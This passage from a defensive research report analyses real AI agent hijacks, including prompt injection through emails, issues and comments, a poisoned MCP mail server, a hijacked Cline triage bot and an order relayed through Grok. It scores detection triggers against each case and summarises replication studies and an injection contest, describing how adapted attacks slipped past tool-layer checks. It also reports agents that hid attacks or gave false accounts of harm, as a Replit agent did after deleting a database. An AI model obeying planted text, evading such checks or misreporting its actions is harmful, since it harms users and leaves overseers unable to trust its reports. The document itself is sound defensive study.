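The connection between the attacker's text and the address is harder to remove. In all five demonstrations, the agent or browser contacted an address that the attacker had supplied in a form, comment, email, chat message or memory entry. Software could therefore check where an address came from as well as where it leads, and hold any request to an address taken from untrusted text when the context also contains private data. This combination of triggers 2 and 4 would have fired before the harm point in all five cases if it covered images as well as tool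 calls and if memory entries kept their labels. It would have fired even when the destination was trusted or the data was encoded.

The combined check would also hold many legitimate requests. Opening links from emails is much of what ShadowLeak's user wanted the agent to do, and a mailbox nearly always contains private data. The check would not help once an attacker had the credentials from AgentCorruption, because no agent is involved after that.

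### Who could have seen the earliest signal?

A signal is useful only to someone who can observe it and stop the next step.

| Case | Earliest signal | Who could have seen it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | A trusted domain expired | Salesforce | From the expiry to the theft |
| CamoLeak | A hidden comment addressed to an AI model | GitHub | Until someone asked Copilot about the pull request |
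| ShadowLeak | An email with planted, possibly invisible instructions | The customer's mail filter and OpenAI | Until the user asked for research |
| AgentCorruption | A message asking for credentials | The company running the agent, if it logged prompts | Probably seconds |
| Planted memory | A change to one agent's memory under another agent's role | The company running the agent, if it logged changes, and AWS | Until the next conversation |

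The user doesn't appear in the table. Unlike in the Slack and GitHub demonstrations, a careful user had little to notice in these five cases, because the early signals were in text they had no reason to open or in records they could not reach.

Customers could have seen the beginning of ShadowLeak but not its end. To run the combined check, a company would need access to the agent's context and to each proposed request before it was sent. OpenAI had that access, as did Salesforce and GitHub for their own assistants.

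Responsibility was more divided in AgentCorruption. The company chose the agent's tools and could have given it a narrower role, while AWS supplied the default role and the service that issued the credentials. Checking only the agent's answers would have missed the theft, and monitoring only the cloud account would have revealed it only after the attacker began using the credentials. The company needed to read the agent's records and the cloud account's records together, as Elastic's guide instructs analysts to do after an alert.

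## Which signals preceded hijacks that caused real losses?

Researchers who demonstrate a hijack usually stop once they have shown that data can be stolen, whereas thieves go on to steal. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, nine days after using one of its internal AI tools to get closer to its wallets. Three smaller attacks also affected real users or involved real money: a mail tool that secretly copied messages to a stranger, an altered release of the coding assistant Cline, and a transfer of crypto tokens relayed through the chatbot Grok.

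### Five months at Binance

Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October that it suspected one engineer's compromised laptop and had found no evidence that a wallet's private key had leaked. Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* quotes Binance's longer report of 3 November, which described a "sophisticated, multi-stage campaign". Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) give most of the dates from that report. The account of the rehearsals comes from Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026), which traced the money on public blockchains.

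| Date | What the attackers achieved | Binance's reported response |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team installs a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that manages other software | Detects it, replaces the computer and changes the credentials |
| September | A second engineer runs a malicious coding test for a fake employer | None |
| 20 October | From the second engineer's computer, and with an internal AI tool, they reach two wallet engineers' systems and find a token for deploying software | None |
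| 28 October | They begin to rehearse on public blockchains, using their own wallets | None |
| 29 October | They deploy a malicious script that can reach the service that signs Binance's payments | None before the theft |
| 29 October, 20:05 UTC | The first stolen funds leave | Notices abnormal movements and begins to suspend withdrawals |

The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft, and North Korea denies it.

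The June infection is a clear example of the changed-component trigger. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the engineer wanted an AI coding assistant and clicked a malicious advert. Binance noticed the anomaly and cleaned up the computer, but by then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who his colleagues were.

He may have been targeted twice. Radar Digital counts three engineers whose computers the attackers reached across the whole campaign. That total fits the known steps only if one of the two wallet engineers in October was the man from June, and Reuters' wording also suggests he was. If so, the first alarm had pointed to one of the people who needed watching four months in advance. But such alarms were probably not rare. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Binance says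 it stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026. The case may also have looked closed because someone had already replaced the infected laptop.

The September attack was harder to spot from outside. Someone posing as a project director approached the second engineer on a genuine recruitment platform, and several rounds of interviews followed. The coding test then replaced a real development tool on his computer with a malicious one that took commands from the attackers. Software that compared the tool with its approved version could have raised an alert at that point, at least four weeks before the theft.

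Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, suggests in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that embarrassment can also prevent such a warning. An employee who suspects a fake interview must admit to job hunting to report it, though Segal has no information that this happened at Binance. He recommends promising in advance not to punish people for such reports, and running strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine, which protects the company even if nobody notices anything.

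### Four minutes, twenty minutes or four hours

Press reports disagree about how long the theft lasted, mostly because they measure different parts of it. The four-minute figure covers only the first currency. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, the attackers moved 233.46 million XRP out of five hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. Donnelly's figure of about 20 minutes covers most of the money, including a single transaction at 20:24 that took about $2.53 billion from Binance's biggest Ethereum wallet. The last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56, so the whole theft lasted 3 hours and 51 minutes.

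The theft continued after Binance began suspending withdrawals because the attackers no longer depended on the withdrawal system. They had got the big Ethereum wallet to sign an authorisation that gave their own program control of it. Such authorisations have legitimate uses, such as bundling several payments into one. Once this one took effect, the attackers could empty the wallet without another signature from Binance. The exchange had to devise a special procedure to revoke the authorisation, and finished revoking it for one wallet at 00:10. At 21:29, well before the last theft, Binance had announced that users' funds were safe.

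A trigger that fired at 20:09 was too late to save the first XRP, but it was 15 minutes ahead of the $2.53 billion transaction at 20:24. Donnelly also traced two later transfers, of 780 million and 43 million USDC, a token worth about a dollar. The three transactions total about $3.35 billion, more than half of everything stolen. A theft in instalments has several harm points, so an alarm that misses the first can still prevent large losses if it stops the right system. Here that was the signing service, because stopping customer withdrawals left the other route open.

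### Is this a hijack at all?

This theft is a borderline case of hijacking. It meets the definition because someone other than the engineer used the AI tool with the engineer's access. But no account of the theft describes a fault in the tool or text planted for it to read. As far as outsiders can tell, the tool did what its user asked, and the user was an intruder using an employee's computer. Few people would say a remote-login program had been hijacked if an intruder misused it in the same way. The case is closer to AgentCorruption, where the attacker was also the agent's user, than to EchoLeak.

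Segal thinks the incident was new because the victim had AI, whether or not the attackers did. He lists the other steps, including a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter and an overly broad deployment permission, and says "None of it required a model". He also calls this the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

That seems right as a description of the record, but it doesn't establish how much the tool mattered. It may have found a route the attackers would otherwise have missed, or it may only have saved them some time. Binance has not said publicly what the tool was, what it could access or what the attackers asked it to do. Landymore's headline blames the theft on "vibe coding" (letting AI write one's software), which goes beyond the known facts. The engineer in June was installing a coding assistant, but the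 infection came from an advert and a fake copy of an ordinary tool.

### Scoring the AI tool and the wallets

The two steps need separate scores. Both columns below measure lead time before the first transfer, at 20:05 on 29 October, so any signal that fired when the attackers used the AI tool would have come nine days early.

| Trigger | AI tool, 20 October | Wallets, 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detector alert | Silent | Silent |
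| 2. Untrusted text in context | Silent | Silent |
| 3. Task mismatch | Cannot tell | In time, if software matches each payment to a customer's request |
| 4. New destination | Cannot tell | In time, but very weak |
| 5. Sensitive content going out | Cannot tell | Silent |
| 6. Wider audience | Cannot tell | Silent |
| 7. Changed component | In time, if it covers engineers' computers | In time, if software checks new programs before they run |
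| 8. Unusual action or rate | Cannot tell | In time with a limit before signing, otherwise late for the first transfers |

The first two triggers would not have fired because, according to public reports, the attackers planted no text. Their requests came through an employee's own account, so software would have labelled them as the employee's. The request in SearchLeak would also have been labelled as the user's, but software could have recorded that its text came from a link. It would have had no similar sign that a request came from a compromised laptop.

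As in AgentCorruption, comparing the tool's actions with the request would have revealed nothing, because the attackers wrote the request. Comparing the actions with the engineer's job might have exposed the attempt to reach the wallet team's computers if he had no reason to use them, but he may have worked with them regularly. It's also unclear whether a check for first-time actions would have helped, because the public record doesn't show whether his account had contacted those computers before, or whether the tool kept a log that anyone reviewed.

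Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool. The attackers may have altered it, in which case trigger 7 might have fired on the tool itself, or Binance may have rebuilt it only as a precaution. Binance's findings are still preliminary, and it has hired independent experts to review them.

A hot wallet pays out because a customer has requested a withdrawal, so the best check for task mismatch there is ordinary software, with no language model involved, that looks for the matching request before signing. No real customer had requested the attackers' first payments. If the signing service did check for matching requests, the attackers must have got around it. Donnelly notes that hot wallets pay without human involvement, and that Binance's own keys signed everything the attackers submitted.

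A new destination is almost useless as a signal here, because the big Ethereum wallet alone had sent 18.9 million transactions and customers constantly withdraw to addresses the exchange has never seen. The amount is much better evidence. The 20:24 transaction left exactly one unit of ether in a wallet that had held more than $2.5 billion in assets, which no customer's withdrawal would do. But a limit on payments from the signing service could not have held that transaction, because it needed no signature. The last useful place to stop it was the authorisation a few minutes earlier. The attackers had the wallet sign fifty near-identical copies of the authorisation because they could not predict which one would be valid when it arrived. Software could have stopped all fifty by holding any signature that gave away control of the wallet, while still allowing payments freely.

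Binance had another chance to detect the attack when the attackers deployed the malicious script. They had to install it as a new program inside Binance's systems before it could request signatures. A check that allowed only approved programs to run would have raised an alert before 20:05, though the time between the deployment and the first transfer is not public. The check would have had to require more than a valid token, such as a second engineer's approval, because the token the attackers found on 20 October let them deploy software.

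### Nine days

Defenders had a fraction of a second to respond to EchoLeak, whereas the Binance attackers waited nine days after gaining access to the wallet engineers' systems before using them. The time available affects which triggers are useful. Elastic's rule for misused cloud credentials fired too late in AgentCorruption, but in the Binance case a similar alert on 20 October would have left more than a week to question the engineer, cancel the deployment token and replace three computers.

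The final rehearsals were another possible signal, at least in hindsight. The attackers spent about 37 hours preparing in public, and about four hours before the Binance attack they tested the exact program they would use in it. They ran these tests on their own wallets with a few dollars at a time, and nothing connected those wallets to Binance. A monitor that recognised the program as dangerous could therefore have warned every exchange to watch for it, but could not have identified Binance as the next target.

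### The mail server that copied every message

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that an MCP server called postmark-mcp had begun to steal its users' email. The package let an agent send messages through the mail service Postmark, which had no part in making it. Fifteen versions worked properly, but the next included an extra line of code that blind-copied every message to the package's developer.

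This was a real attack, but the number of victims is uncertain. The package had around 1,500 downloads a week. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using it, assuming that roughly a fifth of the downloads were in active use. The developer removed the package from the public library after Koi made contact, but copies already on users' machines would have kept working.

The sequence is short:

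1. The developer publishes the altered version.
2. A user's computer installs it.
3. The user asks an agent to send an email, and the agent calls the tool correctly.
4. The tool adds the hidden recipient and passes the email to Postmark.
5. Postmark delivers both copies.

The harm occurred at step 5. The model had read no hostile text and proposed nothing the user didn't want, so triggers 1, 2 and 3 had nothing to detect. A check for new destinations or a wider audience would also have missed this if it ran at the tool call, where it worked best in the GitHub case, because the agent's call named only the intended recipient and the second address was added afterwards, inside the tool.

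A confirmation prompt would have failed for the same reason, since it would have shown the user a perfectly correct email.

The remaining signal is the changed component, which had a lead of three steps. Comparing a hash of the tool's description, which worked when Wang and colleagues rebuilt a different case, might have missed this change because the new line was in the code and could leave the description unchanged. Comparing a hash of the whole package would have raised an alert at step 2, but also at each of the earlier harmless updates. Someone would therefore have had to read the new code, or at least ask why a mail tool now contained a fixed address.

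Postmark could have seen one more signal. If many unrelated customers suddenly began sending hidden copies to the same address, Postmark could have found that pattern in its own records from the first day. Individual customers could not, because each saw only its own mail.

### The altered release of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of its command-line program that also installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, without asking users. They downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in the approximately eight hours it was available. OpenClaw is a legitimate product, not malware, and no large loss is known to have followed. However, OpenClaw can run commands on a computer, and the same method could have installed malware.

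The attacker's route to the credential probably began with planted text. Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort new issues on GitHub, and the bot could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone could hijack it by opening an issue, and that doing so could give an attacker the credentials for publishing releases. He reported this on 1 January and, after getting no answer, published it on 9 February. Khan says that he tested only a copy of the project, and that someone else found his test and used it against Cline.

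1. The attacker opens an issue with planted instructions.
2. The bot reads it and runs a command.
3. The attacker gets from there to a publishing credential.
4. The attacker publishes the altered version.
5. Users install it.

Cline's users were harmed at step 5. Untrusted text was present from the start, but it was a weak signal because the bot's whole job was to read issues written by strangers. Task mismatch at step 2 was a much stronger signal, because sorting a bug report into a category doesn't require installing or running anything. A bot that couldn't run commands could not have opened this route.

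As in AgentCorruption, the attack no longer involved the agent after step 3, so only the later triggers could help. Unlike its predecessor, the altered release ran a script on installation, which would have triggered a check on changed components. A user who waited a day before accepting updates would have been safe even without a check, because Cline had withdrawn the version by then.

The developers also had a direct warning from Khan's publication. They removed the vulnerable bot within about half an hour of it and began replacing credentials, but one publishing credential stayed active, and the attacker used it eight days later. As at Binance in June, the warning came in time but the clean-up was incomplete.

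### An order relayed through Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. Bankrbot is a separate agent that trades crypto when people post orders to it on X, and it had linked a wallet to Grok's account. In May 2026, someone used Grok to give orders to Bankrbot.

1. The attacker sends the wallet a membership token that unlocks more kinds of transfer.
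2. The attacker posts an encoded message and asks Grok to translate it.
3. Grok posts the translation, which is an order to Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot prepares a transfer to the attacker.
5. The transfer goes through.

The attacker received about 3 billion DRB tokens, which press reports valued at $150,000 to $200,000, and later returned most of the money. Step 5 is the point of harm because a blockchain transfer normally can't be reversed without the recipient's cooperation.

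The attacker asked Grok for a translation and got one, so a monitor that compared Grok's answer with the request would have found a good match. The untrusted-text trigger was present at Grok, which was reading a stranger's post, but Grok routinely reads strangers' posts. The trigger was absent at Bankrbot, the only one of the two that could move money, because the order came from the account that owned the wallet, which is the most trusted author Bankrbot could have. A label on the stranger's text would have helped only if it had travelled with the translation from one company's agent to the other's, and a public post has no place for such a label.

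Bankrbot could instead have checked the transfer. Ordinary software can detect the specific combination of a large payment to an address the wallet had never paid and a recent, unexpected gift that expanded what the wallet could do. A check for that combination would have flagged the transfer at step 4 without anyone decoding the message. Bankrbot could also have required a different kind of confirmation for an account whose posts anyone can influence by asking it a question.

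| Trigger | Mail server | Cline | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detector alert | Silent | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| 2. Untrusted text in context | Silent | In time, 4 steps | In time at Grok, 3 steps, but silent at Bankrbot |
| 3. Task mismatch | Silent | In time, 3 steps | Silent |
| 4. New destination | Silent at the tool call | Cannot tell | In time, 1 step |
| 5. Sensitive content going out | Silent at the tool call | Cannot tell | Silent |
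| 6. Wider audience | Silent at the tool call | Silent | Silent |
| 7. Changed component | In time, 3 steps, if it covers the code | In time, 1 step, if it runs before installation | Silent |
| 8. Unusual action or rate | Silent for each customer | Cannot tell | In time, 1 step, if software knows the wallet's history |

### What stolen access and altered software change

Changed components appeared in three of these four attacks but in almost none of the demonstrations. This is because researchers who want to show that a model obeys planted text leave everything else as the vendor built it, since any other change would defeat the purpose of the test. Thieves have no such constraint and use whichever way in is easiest. Altering a package also reaches every user who installs it, whereas a planted email has to work on one mailbox at a time.

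Unusual amounts matter more for a related reason. Leaking one key is enough to prove a vulnerability, and it looks like normal use. Thieves generally want all the money, and taking all of it is hard to disguise. The mail server is an exception because it stole a great deal by taking one small, regular copy of each message.

Untrusted text could have given a warning in most of the demonstrations, but it was a less useful signal in the hijacks that caused real losses. It gave no warning in the Binance and mail server cases, and in the Grok case the signal was missing at the agent that held the money. A company that defended only against planted text would have had no warning of the largest of these losses.

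Four cases are too few to show how common each kind of attack is. The known attacks with victims probably overrepresent methods that are easy to detect, because people notice an empty wallet within minutes.

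## What happened when the incidents were rebuilt and defences were tested on them?

In a project they call ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents offline and ran current models on them. This let them test whether another model would have obeyed the same text and whether a check would have stopped the harm. A published account of a hijack can show which signals were present, but it isn't enough to determine either of these. They collected all kinds of AI agent failures, so many of their incidents involve no hijack.

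### How a replication works

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and found 253. A check against the most detailed source available confirmed 244, though 76 of those first needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. They kept 199 incidents in which an action chosen by the agent had caused the harm, and built 108 replications covering 96 of them.

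A replication has two versions. The incident version contains the reported cause, such as a planted email. The matched control is identical except that neutral text of the same length replaces the planted text. If a model causes harm in a share *p*₁ of its incident sessions and a share *p*₀ of its control sessions, the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ estimates the effect of the reported cause. After each session, ordinary code checks the files, payments, sent mail and network log for harm.

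Five models ran every version three times: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, luna and sol. Depending on the model, they caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. The comparison doesn't always isolate the blamed cause, because two replications have no control and in seven others the control differs from the incident version in other ways too.

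### Most real harm had no attacker

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused real harm and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. The other 38 came from vendors' own evaluations and from threat reports. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 incidents with real harm. 62 of those 72 had no attacker. Typically, an agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard. For example, one personal assistant lost its user's instruction to only suggest deletions, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

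Famous exploits such as EchoLeak and the pacman attack show what planted text can do and which signals it leaves, but they are a poor guide to what most often goes wrong. A company that planned its defences around them would install detectors and track strangers' text, and neither would have helped in the 62 incidents without an attacker. Some of the other triggers don't depend on an attacker. A limit on the rate of deletions could have stopped the assistant after a few emails. In another incident, coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories, and a check for a wider audience could have stopped them.

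Still, prompt injection may be more common than 2 in 72 suggests, because the count can't include leaks that nobody noticed. It also leaves out ten attack campaigns that Wang and colleagues list separately because they come from threat reports. A smaller worry is that AI models assigned most of the labels. A model that relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels agreed with them in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker.

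### Old exploits against current models

Twelve of the replications rebuilt prompt-injection exploits on real products, including EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the GitHub MCP attack. The five models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. This rate is low partly because the planted text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with a log. The other 58 provide no evidence about whether the model would have obeyed it.

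AI agents then read the transcripts of failed replications to work out whether the model or the reconstruction had prevented the harm. For four of the exploits, the published report had not mentioned that the original product automatically loaded images in an answer. Without automatic loading, no data would leave even if the model wrote a dangerous image address. Wang and colleagues restored such details in both versions and ran eight of the exploits again. Five of the eight worked against GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and between none and four worked against each of the five current models. ForcedLeak and CamoLeak were among the exploits that worked in these later rounds.

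EchoLeak and the GitHub attack never worked when rebuilt. Claude Haiku 4.5 called the planted requests attacks and refused them. The transfer relayed through Grok failed on all five current models but succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model.

The project's headline figure, that 89% of the replications reproduced the reported harm, includes these reruns and older models. In the main runs, the five current models reproduced 57 of the 108, or 53%.

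### Why a failed replication does not refute a report

Microsoft accepted the EchoLeak report and fixed the flaw, so the flaw was real and something else must explain why the attack failed in the laboratory. The tests probably didn't include the model Copilot used in early 2025, and the researchers' imitation of Copilot may lack some detail that mattered. Of the 51 replications that at first failed on the current models, 11 needed a product detail missing from the report. Published reports also rarely include the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful step.

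Chance is another possibility, because each replication had only 15 incident sessions in the main runs, three for each model. If none of the 15 causes harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. With 30 harmless sessions, the upper end would still be about 11%.

The failure of an old exploit doesn't show that current models resist the technique, because vendors have had more than a year to study EchoLeak and may have trained their models on similar attacks. Wang and colleagues checked whether models recognised the incidents. After reading how each replication began, three models identified the real incident in only 12 of 108 cases, and the five tested models caused harm in those 12 about as often as in the rest. Models are therefore unlikely to have resisted an exploit because they remembered the particular incident, but training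 against that general type of attack could still explain the result.

New attacks still work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes a test that generates attacks from real attack chains, and the company reports that these attacks succeeded against frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such results, but the contest described below supports the same conclusion.

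### Which defences stopped the harm

Wang and colleagues also ran about half of the replications with defences taken from the original reports or the vendors' fixes. For 25 of these 62, they wrote a variant adapted to get around the defence. The table adds up the results for all five models. The defences match the eight triggers only approximately, because the researchers sorted them by how they work, not by what triggers them.

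| Defence | Closest triggers | Harm in the incident as reported | Harm after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model, or a second model that monitors actions | 2 and 3, left to a model's judgement | 26 of 198 sessions | 6 of 15 |
| Tool-layer checks, such as lists of allowed actions, narrow credentials and spending caps | 4, 5, 7 and 8 | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Data-flow tracking | 2, combined with 5 or 6 | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
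| Confirmation by a simulated user | 3, with an ideal judge | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

With tool-layer checks in place, harm occurred in about 4% of sessions, but it rose to 28% when attacks were adapted to get around the checks, ranging from 10% for GPT-5.6-luna to 43% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one replication, software scanned outgoing messages for account balances. The adapted attack was a request for the balances as an attached spreadsheet, which the software was not set up to scan. In another, a check blocked the use of a saved password on a site the user had not named. The adapted attack offered a button that reused a session where the user was already signed in. The harmful action was the same in each case, but it no longer had the form that the check matched. ShadowLeak's encoded data got past OpenAI's software in much the same way.

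Data-flow tracking held up better, probably because a label stays with private data even when the file format changes. All three failures involved Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But each model was tested on the adapted versions only 12 to 14 times, so the tests could easily have missed a failure rate of several per cent in the other three models.

The perfect score for confirmation needs the most caution, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for and never got tired or clicked "Always Allow". In effect, the researchers tested a faultless task-mismatch trigger. Most of the human testers in Anthropic's study did not refuse a plainly dangerous command, which suggests that a real user can fall far short of that.

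Defences that relied on a model's judgement worked much better with some models than with others. With instructions or labels as the defence, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still caused harm in about a quarter of sessions, compared with 7% or less for the other three models.

### Checking a component instead of trusting it

The changed-component trigger had the clearest result. One test rebuilt a flaw from the code editor Cursor, in which a tool changed after approval. The hash check cut harm from 15 of 16 sessions to none. This check works even if neither the user nor the model notices anything suspicious.

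Models are bad at spotting harmful components. Malicious or altered components caused harm in 49% to 73% of incident sessions, more than any other cause on all five models. Untrusted instructions, the category that includes prompt injection, caused harm in 0% to 28%. When a user asks an agent to install a tool, the agent is expected to follow the tool's setup steps. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious installer in 28 of 30 repeated sessions.

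The model also sent mail through a server that secretly added a recipient, as postmark-mcp did, in all 30 of its repeated sessions. This result reflects the server more than the model, since every email sent through the server counted as harm. It does confirm that a monitor cannot detect this kind of attack from the agent's behaviour.

### What the defences cost

A defence that stops an agent from finishing its work will not stay switched on for long. For GPT-5.6-luna, Wang and colleagues report these completion rates:

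| Defence | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 94 of 234 (40%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| Tool-layer checks | 57 of 120 (48%) |
| Data-flow tracking | 18 of 27 (67%) |

The researchers think the agent either waited at the confirmation or needed a step that the simulated user declined. The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without any defence, so the drop in completed tasks seems to come from how one model handles a confirmation prompt. Because the rows cover different sets of replications, data-flow tracking probably did not help GPT-5.6-luna finish more work; the model may have had easier tasks.

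A less disruptive response to a trigger is to warn the agent and let it continue. Wang and colleagues tested this on the replications where each model had failed most often, with harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. After each tool output, they added a note naming the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would delete the live database. Harm fell to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 62% or less for the other models. With a neutral note of the same length, harm stayed between 83% and 98%, so the agents were responding to the warning's content and not just to the interruption.

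Most of these replications had no attacker, however, and a warning relies on the same model that a hijacker is trying to control. Some models also took harmful steps even when the hazard was in their context. In 22 of 49 harmful sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the hazard in its latest tool output but repeated the harmful step in most reruns, even with a warning. Only a hold outside the model would have helped in those sessions.

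### How far the simulation can be trusted

The tests ran in simulated workplaces with made-up data, and all the models used the same simple agent program. To check that program, the researchers ran ten replications of destructive actions in two real products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, and the same models had caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 in the simulation. The similar rates suggest that the simple program gave realistic results for accidents of this kind.

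No such comparison exists for the twelve injection exploits, where the surrounding product matters more. For example, the three safeguards that EchoLeak had to get past were all outside the model. A provider's filters can also change the result. When Wang and colleagues tried a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in the incident version of 30 replications. In the 63 replications that ran properly, the model caused harm in 12% of incident sessions.

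Rebuilding a case also involves guesswork. A different AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, and the two versions gave the same result, harm or no harm, for only 6 of the 11. The totals across many replications are therefore much more reliable than the result for any one incident.

### A contest with fresh attacks

The rebuilt exploits reuse published methods, whereas real attackers can keep changing their text until it works. Participants in the contest that CAISI helped to analyse could do the same. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes across 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through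 its screen.

In each scenario, the attacker could insert text in one place in something the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. The attacker saw the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to aim for. Code checked whether the agent took that action. In most scenarios, a language model also scored the agent's visible answer, and the attack failed if the answer revealed the hijack.

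Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that they were running out of ideas. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on the real-world risk from a single attempt, because a real attacker would rarely see the whole conversation. But an agent that reads thousands of outside texts a day gives attackers many chances, so even a rate of 0.5% is serious. The contest provides no evidence about the detector trigger, because the organisers asked vendors to switch off their filters.

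In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted message gets it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Nothing leaves the mailbox, so the triggers for new destinations, sensitive content and a wider audience would not fire. Marking one email as read is not unusual either. Only the triggers for untrusted text and task mismatch could fire in time, and the mismatch is slight.

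After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. A detector could learn to recognise that template, but an attacker could then rewrite it. Many attacks also failed when rerun on the same model they had originally worked on, which is another reason to treat a single failed replication as weak evidence.

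Gray Swan has kept the contest going. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a new version in October with $300,000 in prizes. Newer models do better on the benchmark that grew out of the contest, but unevenly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol for an attacker who gets 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the five models that almost never fell for the twelve old exploits, so its results on those exploits are weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

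### What the agent tells the user

The contest shows that attackers can often get an agent to carry out an attack and hide it, so a user who watches only the final answer may see no sign of it. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a post on the contest, Dziemian (2026) writes that an attack counted only if the agent also hid it. That is slightly too strong, because 7 of the 41 scenarios checked only the agent's action.

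Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. The published rates imply that its answer passed the concealment test in about half of those cases, compared with about a quarter of the cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 took the action, which it did far less often. Not all of the other answers exposed the hijack, because passing the test in some scenarios also required a false explanation. Even an honest answer usually comes after the action, so it is a late warning.

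The attackers in the contest often told the agent to keep quiet, but agents also misreport their actions without being asked to. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, with no attacker involved, and then gave a false account of what it had done. In the ROGUE-AI tests, agents omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. This is why Wang and colleagues used code to determine whether harm had occurred.

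The agent's text was no better as an early warning. The researchers had a model read 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had read something that showed the hazard before the harm occurred, but in none of the 164 did the agent name the hazard before acting. This may be partly because an agent that recognises a hazard stops, so its session is not among the harmful ones. Even so, a monitor that waits for the agent to voice doubts would have missed all 164.

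### Logs that do not show where the text came in

If the agent's account is unreliable, an investigator has to turn to the logs. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) explain that these are often not enough. The logs typically record steps such as planning, searching the web or recalling a memory, but usually not the function call (a single operation in the program's code) through which the malicious text entered.

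The main example is GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research summaries from web pages and a collection of documents. One summary contained false information. An analyst could use the log to rule out the web pages and a simple model error, which left a poisoned document as the likely cause. But the collection could hold hundreds of documents, and the log did not show which operation had loaded the bad one. The program's code contained 1,895 places where outside content might have entered. Clues from the log reduced these only to 1,518, which would have taken hours to check by hand.

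Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that links the steps in a log to the parts of the code that carry them out. An analyst using Origin found the right entry point in all eight incidents they studied, across five programs, with two to four queries per incident. In one incident, an attacker's chat message had entered the program's memory and influenced a later conversation with another user, much like the planted memories in AgentCorruption. Origin traced the text through both sessions.

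After finding the entry point, an analyst can identify and remove the poisoned file only if the program logged what it loaded there. Otherwise, the analyst can only tell the developers where to add a log entry to help with future incidents.

Origin also works only for programs whose code fixes the order of the main steps. Cai and colleagues leave out agents in which the model chooses each next step as it goes, including the agent in the pacman attack and most coding agents. For those agents, software would have to record the source of each text when the agent reads it. The untrusted-text trigger can't fire without that same record.

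## How often would the same triggers fire on ordinary work?

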